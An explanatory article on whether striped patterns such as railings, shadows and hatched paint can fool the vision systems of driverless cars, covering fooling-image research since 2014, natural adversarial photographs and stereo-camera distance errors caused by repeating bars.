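# Can striped patterns be mistaken for objects by the vision systems of driverless cars?

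## What the question is and how a driverless car sees

In 2014 an image-recognition program labelled a picture of plain yellow and black bars a "school bus", with more than 99% confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had generated the picture by computer, along with many others that people cannot recognise as anything, to test whether such programs report objects that are not there. The program was a neural network, which means it had learned from over a million labelled photographs instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Driverless cars use similar networks to find vehicles, people and barriers in their camera images.

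Striped patterns are common on roads. Railings cast barred shadows, lorries leave parallel tyre marks, and road crews paint crossings and hatched areas and put up striped warning boards. If a car's software mistook one of these patterns for an obstacle, the car might brake or swerve unnecessarily. The 2014 result made this worry reasonable but did not settle it, because the network only had to name a still picture that filled its whole view. A car's software has to find objects in a moving scene, work out how far away they are, and use this information to steer and brake.

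### From the camera to the brakes

A frame from a forward-facing camera reaches the car's computer as a grid of numbers, a few for each pixel. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, says the newest cameras on its robotaxis have 17 megapixels (Waymo, 2026).

A detector then finds the objects in the frame and labels each one. It can treat the rest of the frame as background, so it has a way to reject stripes. The network of 2014 lacked this option because it was a classifier, which gives a whole image one label from a fixed list, and its list had no entry for "nothing here". The detector also gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software drops any detection that scores below a threshold the engineers chose. The score need not equal the chance that the label is right, so a network can give 0.99 to a hundred pictures and be wrong about all of them.

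Next the software has to estimate the object's distance, which a single flat image does not directly contain. One simple method multiplies the camera's focal length (in pixels) by the object's known width, then divides by its width in the image. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a bus 2.5 metres wide that spans 100 pixels is 2,000 × 2.5 ÷ 100 = 50 metres away. But a striped board half a metre wide and 10 metres away also spans 100 pixels. If the detector labels the board a bus, this method places it 50 metres away instead of 10. Many newer systems use a network that learns the relation between appearance and distance, and some cars carry a stereo camera, two cameras side by side that estimate distance from how far each point shifts between their images.

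Tracking links the detections in successive frames. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, a car moves about 46 centimetres between frames, and a real obstacle should grow in the image at a matching rate. Trackers commonly ignore an object that appears in only one frame, which removes much of the random error. This removes less of the error that a shadow or a fence might cause, because the pattern stays in view for seconds and may get the same wrong label in each frame. But the stripes also widen and change angle as the car approaches, so a label that depends on one exact view will not last.

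Sensor fusion combines the camera's results with those of any radar or lidar into one estimate of what is around the car. Software then predicts where each object will go and plans a path. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, the planning software weighs the car's speed, the movements of others and the grip of the road, then sends a command to electronic brakes, while the anti-lock and stability systems keep the car from skidding. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an additional stage, in which a separate program checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo says the program is meant to block paths that break a limit or risk a collision, so a needless stop might well pass the check.

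Not all real systems follow this order or divide the work this way. NVIDIA, which supplies the processors in the robotaxis of Amazon's company Zoox, describes a sequence in which fusion comes before perception, so the recognition software works on the combined data. Waymo has replaced many small modules (one for pedestrians, one for cars, one for traffic lights) with a few large networks. The most integrated design is "end-to-end", in which one network takes in pixels and puts out steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) attributes that approach to Tesla. A purely end-to-end car may have no stage at which an engineer could see that it had labelled something a "bus", and an error caused by stripes would show only in how the car drove.

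### What each sensor measures, and which cars carry it

A camera records light, so it depends on daylight or lamps and on contrast between an object and its background. It is the sensor used to read signs and the colour of traffic lights. Stripes affect it more directly than the other sensors, because the edge of a dark shadow can look much like the edge of a dark object in an image.

Lidar sends out its own light in laser pulses and measures distance and shape from the time they take to return, as DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı* explains. A pulse that returns after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres, so the surface is 30 metres away. Many pulses together build up a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. Radar works similarly with radio waves, and also measures an object's speed directly from the change in the echo's frequency. It captures far less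 detail than a camera but, as Waymo points out, it works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

Lidar detects a flat road where a railing casts its shadow, and a row of bars where the railing itself stands. A second sensor can therefore correct a camera that mistakes shadows, tyre marks or paint for objects, provided that the software that combines their data gives the second sensor enough weight. DonanımHaber reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in 2025 that lidar and radar can reduce safety because their data conflict with the cameras'. Waymo, however, found that visibility was far better with all three sensors than with one or more removed, according to Axios. Both companies have invested heavily in the designs they are defending, and neither claim is about stripes in particular.

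The fleets on the road in late 2026 use different sets of sensors. Waymo runs two generations of car. The older Jaguars carry 29 cameras and five lidars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*, while the newer system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo (2024) gives the newer system a range of up to 500 metres. Zoox (2025) lists cameras, radars and lidars for its robotaxi, and NVIDIA also lists infrared sensors and microphones.

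Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and its production cars have no lidar. International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis carry passengers in Texas and Florida, and in the San Francisco Bay Area with a safety supervisor. Tesla's vehicles are no longer a small share of driverless cars. On 17 November, Texas had 1,507 Tesla vehicles registered for driverless operation and 1,321 of Waymo's, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though registered cars may not be carrying riders.

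Driver-assistance systems, which leave a person responsible for the driving, do not all use the same sensors. Tesla states that the Model 3 and Model Y for Europe and the Middle East have no radar and rely on cameras. When Tesla first dropped radar, other makers usually combined a camera with radar. General Motors' hands-free system, Super Cruise, used both, along with maps the company had made with lidar. A result about stripes and cameras may therefore apply fully to one car and only partly to another.

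### Three kinds of error

"Mistaken for an object" can cover three different failures, and a study of one may say little about the others.

**A pattern can be labelled as an object**, as in the school bus example of 2014. On a road, the equivalent would be a detector labelling a railing's shadow as a barrier, causing the car to brake. Everyday sights that nobody designed to deceive a machine can be mislabelled. ASCII.jp's *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由 Waymoが明かした自動運転の壁と自社製プロセッサー* (2026) reports that Daniel Rosenband, who leads Waymo's computing hardware, showed a conference an image in which what appears to be a red balloon, floating in front of a traffic light, is mistaken for a red light. However, the balloon is not striped, and it has the colour and roughly the outline of a red light, whereas a shadow seldom resembles the object it is mistaken for so closely.

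A driverless car may mistake a pattern for a road marking or the edge of the road. For example, a lorry braking hard might leave two dark lines that curve out of the lane, or a strip of sealant over a crack might shine in low sun. Software that takes such a line for a lane marking will steer along it. The system detects no phantom object, so the car will probably drift to one side rather than stop. Tesla tells drivers not to use Autosteer, its lane-keeping function, on highways where the lane markings are "absent, faded or ambiguous". Lidar's shape measurements help less here, since a tyre mark and a painted line are both flat. A stored map of the lanes, which Waymo's cars also use, may help more.

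A driverless car's vision system can place a real striped surface at the wrong distance. The detector may correctly label a picket fence beside a bend, but because the pickets look alike, the software behind a stereo camera may match a picket in the left image with its neighbour in the right. The fence then appears nearer or farther than it is, perhaps near enough to seem to stand in the car's path. An independent measurement of distance would help with this error, but a better list of labels would not.

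### Everyday patterns and optimised patterns

The fence, the shadow and the tyre marks are everyday patterns, which exist on or beside roads and were not designed to deceive a machine. The bars of 2014 were an optimised pattern, which a search procedure found because it makes a particular network err. Researchers also call such patterns adversarial. The bars were also a fooling image, because people cannot recognise them as any object, although according to Slate's *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can’t Tell What’s in These Simple Pictures* (2015), they look somewhat like a bus if you squint.

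The search program made a small random change to an image, ran the result through the network, and kept the change if the score for some label went up. Otherwise it undid the change and tried again. After thousands of rounds, only the highest-scoring images remained. An image of 256 by 256 pixels with three values for each pixel contains 196,608 numbers, and if each can be anything from 0 to 255, there are 256 to the power of 196,608 possible images to search.

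Success in such a search proves that at least one image with the wanted effect exists. It doesn't measure how often a car errs, which is the share of striped scenes it meets on ordinary roads that produce an error. Estimating that share would require taking scenes as they come, including those where nothing goes wrong, whereas the search was designed to find images with the wanted effect.

There are reasons to expect everyday patterns to do less harm. The 2014 pictures resembled nothing in the network's training photographs, whereas road footage used for training contains thousands of fences and shadows, mostly as background. Developers also look for mistakes and retrain their networks. Waymo, for example, describes continuously picking out problem cases from its weekly driving, labelling them and adding them to its training data. This should work better for common patterns than for rare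 ones.

The opposite argument starts from the bars, which show that a network can confidently label an object from a fragment of its appearance, such as yellow beside black, without its overall shape. Ordinary road furniture has similar fragments. Fleets also drive so far that even rare errors could add up. As an invented example, if a car passed ten striped scenes a mile and one in ten million caused an error, there would be 200 errors over 200 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. A test on a few thousand images would almost certainly show no errors at that rate.

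### False positives, false negatives and needless braking

A vision system produces a false positive when it reports an object that is not there, and a false negative when it misses a real one. On an empty road at walking pace, a designer would be roughly right to accept any number of false positives to avoid a single false negative, because a car that stops for a shadow has not hit anyone.

Braking for something that isn't there can cause a crash in traffic. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, one second (about 28 metres) apart, and the first brakes for a shadow at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. The second driver takes a second and a half to react, by which time the first car is 12 metres per second (about 43 km/h) slower. The second car then brakes equally hard, so that difference remains until it hits the first car, before either has stopped. The second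 driver was following too closely, as many drivers do, but nothing on the road ahead gave any warning. Hard braking can also injure occupants without a collision. BGR reports whiplash and sprains among Waymo and Zoox test drivers after hard braking and sudden manoeuvres, some of which had no clear reason.

Engineers cannot solve the problem just by making the software slower to react, because it would then miss more real obstacles or respond to them later. If they raise the confidence score required for a detection, the software will mistake fewer shadows for barriers, but it will also miss more real barriers, particularly at night or in rain, when scores for real objects tend to drop. Requiring a detection to persist over more frames delays the response. Ten extra frames at 30 frames a second take a third of a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels just over nine metres. Better training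 or a second sensor can reduce both false detections and missed objects, but any given system must still trade one error against the other. This is hardest when a misleading pattern and a real object overlap in one image, as when a pedestrian stands in the barred shadow of a railing.

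## Striped images that classifiers label as objects

The yellow and black bars of 2014 were one of a thousand results. Nguyen and colleagues looked for a high-scoring picture for every label their network could give, and presented the work at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2015. They had hoped that people would recognise the pictures too, but few were recognisable. The typical picture still scored about as high as a real photograph that the network had labelled correctly.

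The network was AlexNet, a classifier with 1,000 labels, trained on 1.3 million photographs from a public collection called ImageNet. Its top-ranked label was wrong for 42.6% of photographs outside its training set, and better networks already existed.

### How the search arrived at stripes

The search ran for all 1,000 labels at once. The program kept an archive of the highest-scoring image so far for each label. At every step it altered a random image from the archive, and the result replaced the stored image for every label on which it scored higher. The best "goldfish" image could therefore become the best "school bus" after a change or two.

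The results depended heavily on what the program could alter. In one version, it altered pixels. Every image began as random noise, and each colour value initially had a one-in-ten chance of changing. Each pixel changed independently of its neighbours, so the final images still looked like television static.

In the other version, the program altered a formula that draws the image by giving each pixel a colour based on its position. Nguyen and colleagues built each formula as a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, from simple functions: a straight line, a bell curve, an S-shaped step and a sine wave. Changing one function alters the whole picture in a regular way.

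The stripes come from the sine wave. Suppose the colour of a pixel depends only on

sin(2π × k × y ÷ 256),

where y is the row and k is a number that the search can change. Because x does not appear, all the pixels in a row have the same colour. Because a sine repeats, the colours come round again every 256 ÷ k rows. With k = 8 the picture has eight identical bands, each 32 rows deep, and if high values give yellow and low values give black, it consists of horizontal yellow and black bars. That is how Auburn University's *Auburn researcher shows how artificial intelligence can be fooled* (2018) describes the school-bus picture. With x in place of y the bars stand upright like a railing, and with x + y they run diagonally, as on a hazard board.

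The formulas also started with as few parts as possible and gained more over time, so the search tried plain, regular pictures before complicated ones. The stripes therefore come partly from the drawing method. A search without a sine wave might have found another pattern that scored just as well.

The drawing method could also produce recognisable objects. On a website called PicBreeder, people had used the same kind of formula to breed pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and many of those pictures look like real things. AlexNet's top label for them was often related to the name the breeder had chosen. The search that produced the striped images rewarded only the network's score, so its images did not have to look like objects to people.

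After 5,000 generations, each of which tried a batch of new images, the median confidence score across the 1,000 labels was 88.11%. The pixel version reached only 21.59% in four times as many generations, although it found images that scored 99% or more for 45 labels. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that the network's median confidence was 60.3% on 50,000 real photographs, and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. A score threshold like the one car software applies to its detections would have let through most of the patterns along with the photographs.

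Nguyen and colleagues ran the same search on LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and within 50 generations produced images that it labelled with 99.99% confidence. Images labelled "1" tended to contain vertical bars, and those labelled "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Fifty separate runs gave similar results. Bars are a reasonable feature to use in recognizing a "1", but LeNet evidently required little else.

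### Repeats, other networks and retraining

Many of the ImageNet pictures repeated one element. To find out whether the repeats mattered, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of them by hand and scored the pictures again. In many cases the score fell slightly. If a network had learned the overall structure of a fox, removing extra ears should have raised the score, because a fox has only one pair. They concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features of objects instead of the whole. Railings and picket fences also repeat one element, so on this evidence a long fence might score only slightly higher than a short one for whatever label the network associates with the bars.

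They also showed the pictures to networks that had not been used in the search. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting values gave the same label to 64.4% of the pictures. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, the share was 17.3% or 20.7%, depending on which network the search had used. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would produce a match for about one picture in a thousand, so the networks relied on some of the same features. High confidence carried over much less often. Even the two nearly identical networks both gave 99% confidence or more to only 6.1% of the pictures. A search based on the average confidence of three different networks still found images that scored above 90% for 231 labels after 4,000 generations.

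A pattern that misleads one carmaker's network has some chance of misleading another's, so the problem could affect more than one fleet. But a second network of a different design would label about four in five of the pictures differently, which makes it a fairly good check on the first.

The researchers tried to fix the problem by retraining the network. They put the fooling images into a new class, trained the network again on the larger set and then repeated the search. With LeNet they did this 15 times, until fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set, but it barely helped. The median score of the new fooling images fell to 72.52% and 76.13% in two rounds but was above 97% in all the others.

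Nguyen and colleagues trained one new network on ImageNet for about ten days, with 9,000 fooling images in a 1,001st class. This time, the median score fell from 88.1% to 11.7% when they repeated the search. They suspected that the data explained the difference, because computer-drawn patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from simple white strokes on black. They then showed the new network 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class, apparently because it had learned to spot the drawing style.

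That remedy would help a driverless car less. A photograph of a barred shadow has the same grain, lighting and colours as other photographs, so a network that has learned to reject computer graphics would not necessarily reject it. Developers would have to collect photographs of real shadows and fences and label them as background.

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* mentions driverless cars once, near the end, as an example of where someone might exploit fooling images and seriously harm others. Its other examples are security cameras and search engines. It does not discuss patterns that occur without an attacker, and its experiment included no road scenes.

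### Why stripes can be enough

AlexNet learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, a task that favors any feature that one class has and the others lack. In ScienceBlog's *Images that fool computer vision raise security concerns*, Jason Yosinski said the networks had encoded only what it takes to tell fire trucks from other classes, not what it takes to produce an image of one. If no other class has broad yellow and black bands, those bands are enough for the label "school bus". Wheels and windows would add little, because many other vehicles have them.

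Nguyen and colleagues explained the high scores by treating every possible image as a point in the network's input space. Training divides this space into regions, one for each label. Photographs of buses fill a small part of the bus region, and the rest contains images that no camera has ever taken. A point far from the region's boundaries gets a high score even if it is also far from every photograph of a bus. A different kind of model, which also estimates how likely an image is to occur, could give such images lower scores, but in 2014 nobody could build one that worked on ImageNet.

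Slate reports that the researchers obtained the label "lizard" from abstract images that looked nothing like one another, which suggests that the network had several cues for lizards, any one of which was enough. A test showing that one pattern is harmless is therefore weak evidence that another is.

The last step of the network makes the problem worse. For each label the network computes a raw score, which can be any number, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into confidence scores that add up to 1:

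confidence in a label = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all labels.

A network with three labels might give an image raw scores of 9 for "bus", 3 for "taxi" and 2 for "fence". Since e^9 is about 8,103, e^3 about 20 and e^2 about 7, "bus" gets 8,103 ÷ 8,130, or 99.7%. Raw scores of 20, 14 and 13 also give "bus" 99.7%, because every term is larger by the same factor, e^11, which cancels out. Scores of 1, −5 and −6 give the same result, because only the differences between the scores affect the percentage.

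The confidence score gives only the bus's share among the labels on the list, so an image with weak evidence for a bus and even weaker evidence for the other two labels can score as high as a perfect photograph of a bus. The 1,001st class in the retraining experiment was an attempt to add "none of these" to that list.

A longer list of labels makes high confidence harder to reach. If the score for "bus" is 6 points higher than each of 999 others, the network's confidence in "bus" is only 29%, and reaching 99% takes a lead of about 11.5 points. This may be why the search did worst on dogs and cats. ImageNet has labels for many breeds, and an image that resembles one spaniel usually resembles another, so the network splits its confidence between them. Nguyen and colleagues suggested this explanation, and also that the network had learned dogs and cats better because it was trained on so many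 photographs of them. These explanations leave it unclear whether a driving system would be easier or harder to fool than an ImageNet classifier. It probably has fewer labels, since it has little use for a hundred breeds of dog, but it may have been trained on far more examples for each label.

#### Texture and spatial frequency

Stripes are among the simplest textures, and networks of that period relied heavily on texture. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) summarises an experiment published the same year by Geirhos and colleagues, who replaced the textures in ImageNet photographs and concluded that classifiers relied on texture and made too little use of an object's shape. The paper also cites work by Brendel and Bethge, whose classifiers ignored where each piece of an image lay and still performed competitively on the ImageNet test. To a network like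 that, a bus and a heap of bus fragments look much the same, so a sheet of yellow and black bars has most of the features it needs to be labelled a bus.

Engineers describe stripes by their spatial frequency, the number of light-and-dark cycles that fit across the image. A striped pattern, or grating, with a single frequency varies smoothly from light to dark as a sine wave, and any greyscale picture is a sum of such gratings at different frequencies, angles and strengths. A row of railings has hard edges, so it contains one main frequency and weaker ones at multiples of it. Tsuzuku and Sato (2019) and Yin and colleagues, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), laid single gratings over ordinary photographs and measured how often the network's label changed. Some frequencies changed the label far more often than others, and Yin and colleagues found that which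 ones did so depended on how the network had been trained. Both studies measured how a grating disturbs the label of something else in the picture, but neither tested whether a network labels a grating on its own as an object.

The frequency of a fence's stripes in the camera image changes as a car drives towards it. If railings 12 centimetres apart face a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, neighbouring bars are 2,000 × 0.12 ÷ 20 = 12 pixels apart in the image from 20 metres away, and 24 pixels apart from 10 metres. At 50 km/h the car covers those ten metres in 0.7 seconds. If a network is weak in one narrow band of frequencies, the railings will be in that band for only a few frames, but they will also pass through many other bands. A fence that runs alongside the road shows many frequencies at once, because its near bars are farther apart in the image than its far bars, and it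 continues to do so for as long as the car is driving beside it.

In the school-bus picture, the network may have responded to yellow beside black. If so, the road features most likely to trigger the same mistake are painted hazard markings and striped barriers, because shadows and tyre marks are nearly colourless. In a later experiment on CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, *FoCLIP* (2025) optimised images to raise their scores. Turning the images grey then cut the scores of the optimised images by 63.2% on average and those of the originals by 8.5%. Those images were not stripes, but the result suggests that some optimised patterns depend on colours that shadows lack.

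### Photographs that nobody altered

According to decomposition.al's *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"* (2016), Ian Goodfellow, one of the researchers who first explained adversarial examples, thought they were unlikely to occur naturally. He meant photographs with tiny changes tailored to a network, and his claim about those is hard to dispute. But ordinary photographs can cause errors for other reasons, and Hendrycks and colleagues set out to collect photographs that do.

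To build ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs, researchers downloaded pictures of 200 kinds of ImageNet object from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where users label what they have photographed. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each picture. They discarded a picture if either network labeled any crop correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear and chose clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 test, 1,452 after the limit on repeats, and 80 after the selection by hand.

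A newly trained ResNet-50 labelled 2.17% of the pictures correctly, compared with at least 90% for an ordinary classifier on normal photographs of the same objects. The score is low partly because the pictures were selected using ResNet-50, but DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, also scored only about 2%. The graduate students who assembled the set estimated that they could label about 90% of it correctly.

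Both networks failed on every crop of about one dragonfly photograph in nine, which gives a rough estimate of how common such errors were. Some of those photographs must have been blurred or wrongly tagged, and a small insect on a busy background is harder to recognise than a lorry. Even so, classifiers of that generation often made errors on unaltered pictures.

Few of the errors the researchers describe involve stripes. They looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and noticed that a network might label thin lines radiating from a point as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of the spider. This is the nearest natural counterpart to the school bus, since a pattern of lines in an ordinary photograph is labelled as an object. They did not count how often this happened. Other errors came from colour, texture or the background. For example, snow led to the label "shovel", and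 a dumpster (a large rubbish skip) led to the label "garbage truck".

One example uses successive frames, which is closer to what a car's camera records. As an alligator swam, the network's label switched between unrelated things, including a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The tracking stage of a car's software would probably discard most of these labels.

Reliance on texture was real, but it cannot have been the main reason for these particular failures, because training meant to reduce it barely helped. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a remedy that Geirhos and colleagues had proposed. They trained a network on photographs with textures borrowed from works of art, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. The network's score on ImageNet-A rose by 0.13 percentage points. Using ten times more training data raised the score by 9.24 points, and changes in network design helped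 more. A large version of Res2Net reached 22.4%, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others, reached 28.2%.

A companion set, ImageNet-O, is closer to the false positives that concern a driverless car. It contains 2,000 photographs of things that fit none of the network's 1,000 labels but that ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence. The test measures whether a network's confidence is lower for these unfamiliar things than for familiar ones, on a scale where chance gives about 17% and perfect separation gives 100%. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, again partly because the photographs were chosen to fool it. The vision transformer, which was not used to choose them, scored 24.8%. So for everyday photographs, too, high confidence was poor evidence that the thing pictured fit any of the labels.

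Scores on ImageNet-A have since risen steeply. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) covers 962 classifiers. Of these, 801 still scored below 30% on ImageNet-A, but scores climbed fast among those that got more than 80% on the ordinary ImageNet test. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives scores between 69.3% and 87.3% for five large image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. The best score is close to the human estimate. The encoders' training sets are so large that they may include some of the test photographs, and ImageNet-A was built to defeat a ResNet-50, so it is a weaker test of the remaining weaknesses of networks that work differently. Still, these figures very likely reflect a large improvement on difficult natural pictures.

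### Whether the effect persists in newer networks

Searches for fooling images still succeed. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) rebuilt the 2014 search and ran it on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They also ran it for longer, with 25 times as many trials for each label, and added a simpler search. This starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one pixel at a time and keeps the change if the score for the chosen label rises.

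Median confidence in the chosen label, in per cent:

| Network | Patterns, search as in 2014 | Patterns, longer search | Pixel noise, search as in 2014 | Dots on a black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81 | 99.15 | 25.89 | 96.85 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62 | 81.82 | 28.67 | 98.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48 | 92.41 | 95.08 | 99.61 |

The AlexNet figures are close to those of 2014, which makes the original result more credible. Regular patterns, which include stripes, worked less well on both newer networks when the search was short, but worked on all three networks when it was longer. The transformer was more vulnerable than ResNet-50 to every kind of image, and was the only network that plain noise fooled easily. The dots changed less than 4% of the pixels, so the image remained almost entirely black.

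Gupta and colleagues also tried retraining, but their evidence does not quite support their conclusion that it offers no meaningful protection. They retrained only the last layer of each network and left the earlier layers, which compute the features, unchanged. The median for patterns then fell slightly for AlexNet and the transformer and rose from 51.62% to 60.05% for ResNet-50. The 2014 researchers had trained the whole ImageNet network, and the score fell to 11.7%. Nobody seems to have repeated that full training on a modern transformer.

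The newest experiment used OpenCLIP, an encoder that learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv3, which learned from pictures alone. Neither has a fixed list of labels. Each turns a picture into a list of numbers, and software can name the picture by finding the candidate with the nearest list. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, started from a white image for each of 1,000 targets, proposed 50,000 changes and kept those that brought the image nearer to the target. Fewer than 1% of the colour values changed, and to a person the finished image looks like a white square with some coloured dots. It was nearest to its intended target in 94.1% of cases for OpenCLIP and 85.8% for DINOv3.

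DINOv3 is a strong network by other measures. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a result on ImageNet-A close behind that of one leading encoder and ahead of another's. An encoder can therefore do well on difficult photographs and still fail on a nearly blank picture that a search has tailored to it. Better performance on natural images has not eliminated the gap that Nguyen and colleagues found, and for the same reason, that gap is weak evidence of how a network handles a photograph of a fence.

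Several details in *SPOOK* suggest that such images would seldom arise by accident. Random dots did not work, and the search had to aim at a particular target. It worked best when it started from a plain canvas, which is unlike a street scene. When the researchers blended a finished image with a real photograph of the target, the match was often worse than for either picture alone. Images made for one encoder also transferred poorly to the other. These findings concern dots, however. Broad stripes are simpler and more robust, and the transfer rates from 2014 show that regular images carry over between networks better than the dot images do.

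#### Is texture still the problem?

The evidence on texture is less settled. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) cites earlier studies which found that vision transformers relied more on shape than convolutional networks did, the older type that includes AlexNet and ResNet-50, and that CLIP relied strongly on shape. The usual test presents an object with the shape of one class and the texture of another and records which one the label matches. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) applied such a test to small images and found that standard networks still mostly followed the texture, while networks trained with the help of language relied markedly more on shape.

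*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) casts doubt on the test itself. The test showed no clear preference for shape in OpenCLIP models, although other evidence had led researchers to expect one, and the paper attributes this to a fault in the test. If that is right, some of the older findings on texture may also need rechecking. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that these models, which answer questions about pictures in words, recognise both shapes and textures well below human level. They do much better with the shapes of familiar objects than with abstract ones. People in the same study did almost perfectly with both.

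The most useful experiment for driverless cars would be to run a large number of photographs of railings, barred shadows and hatched paint, not selected for difficulty, through a current network and count the wrong labels. None of the studies above did this. ImageNet has a label for chain-link fences, so networks trained on it can label at least one striped or meshed pattern correctly, and the 2014 search produced a picture for that label that people could recognise. ImageNet has no label for shadows or tyre marks, so these classifiers have to label them as something else.

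## Stripes and errors of distance in stereo cameras

A stereo camera misjudges distance when it matches a fence picket in one image with the neighboring picket in the other. This error follows from geometry, so an ordinary railing can cause it, whereas the school-bus error of 2014 depended on what one network had learned.

### How two cameras measure distance

Suppose two identical cameras face straight ahead, a distance B apart. A point Z metres ahead and X metres to the right of the left camera appears f × X ÷ Z pixels to the right of the centre of the left image, where f is the focal length in pixels. The right camera stands B metres further over, so in its image the same point appears at f × (X − B) ÷ Z. Subtracting the second position from the first removes X and leaves the disparity d, the shift between the two images:

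d = f × B ÷ Z, and therefore Z = f × B ÷ d.

If two cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels are 0.3 metres apart, a surface 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels, and one 50 metres away has a disparity of 6. An error of one pixel changes the measured distance of the nearer surface by about 30 centimetres. It puts the farther one at 43 or 60 metres, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes stereo distances as accurate close up and less so far away. A spacing of 0.3 metres is common in autonomous-driving systems, according to *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025).

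A simple program finds the disparity by taking a small block of pixels from the left image and comparing it with blocks at successive shifts along the same row of the right image. For each shift, it measures how much the two blocks differ, for example by their total difference in brightness, and it keeps the shift with the smallest difference. On a wall with cracks and stains, usually only one shift fits well.

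### Why stripes fit several distances

Now put a railing across the view at 10 metres, with its bars 0.1 metres apart. In the image the bars repeat every f × p ÷ Z pixels, where p is their real spacing, so the period here is 1,000 × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 10 pixels. Say each period has five light pixels of brightness 200 and five dark ones of brightness 50. At the correct shift of 30 pixels, light falls on light and the cost is close to zero. At 35 pixels every light pixel meets a dark one, and the cost is as high as it can be. At 40 pixels the bars line up again, each with its neighbour, and the cost drops back to nearly zero. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write this as

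C(d) ≈ C(d + n × s),

where C is the matching cost, s is the period in pixels and n is any whole number. A disparity of 40 pixels corresponds to 7.5 metres and one of 20 pixels to 15 metres. If the software slips by two bars, it gets 6 or 30 metres. Camera noise, or dirt on one of the bars, may decide which distance wins.

Combining the two formulas gives every distance that fits:

possible distance = Z × B ÷ (B + n × p).

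The focal length has cancelled out, so a camera with more pixels has the same possible false distances, although it may detect more of the small differences between bars. The possible errors depend on how far apart the stripes are compared with the cameras. If the stripes are farther apart than the cameras, matching the wrong stripe can only make the surface appear too near, because appearing too far would require a negative disparity, which no real surface has. Railings whose bars are closer together than the cameras can appear too near or too far.

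By the same formula, a slip of one bar puts the railing at a fixed fraction of its true distance. In the example the fraction is three-quarters, so the software reads 7.5 metres when the railing is 10 metres away, and 6 metres when it is 8 metres away. A tracker that discards objects seen in only one frame would keep this one, because it approaches smoothly. But it appears to approach at only three-quarters of the car's speed, so to a car travelling at 50 km/h, the railing would seem to be moving along the road ahead at 12.5 km/h, about as fast as a slow cyclist. Software that has identified the object as a railing could treat that motion as a sign of a bad match. If the slip changes from frame to frame, the railing appears to jump back and forth, which is easier to detect.

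### Fences, shadows and crossings

The error is largest for a fence that faces the car, as at a sharp bend or the end of a road. The camera sees a fence that runs alongside the road nearly edge-on. If that fence stands three metres to one side, bars 0.1 metres apart are about 3 pixels apart in the image at a distance of 10 metres. Matching a bar to its neighbour then places that part of the fence at roughly 9 or 11 metres, still beside the road. The problem is also limited by distance, because even on a fence that faces the car, these bars are less than 2 pixels apart beyond about 50 metres, and the example camera can no longer separate them.

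An error of distance can also make a flat pattern appear to be a raised object, even if no network labels it as one. Suppose the same railing casts a barred shadow on the road 10 metres ahead, and the cameras are 1.5 metres above the ground. That piece of road appears 1,000 × 1.5 ÷ 10 = 150 pixels below the horizon. If the software places it 7.5 metres away instead, those 150 pixels correspond to a point only 1.125 metres lower than the cameras, which is 37.5 centimetres above the road.

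| Slip | Disparity (pixels) | Distance (metres) | Apparent height of a flat shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bars nearer | 50 | 6 | 60 cm above the road |
| One bar nearer | 40 | 7.5 | 38 cm above the road |
| None | 30 | 10 | level with the road |
| One bar farther | 20 | 15 | 75 cm below the road |
| Two bars farther | 10 | 30 | 3 m below the road |

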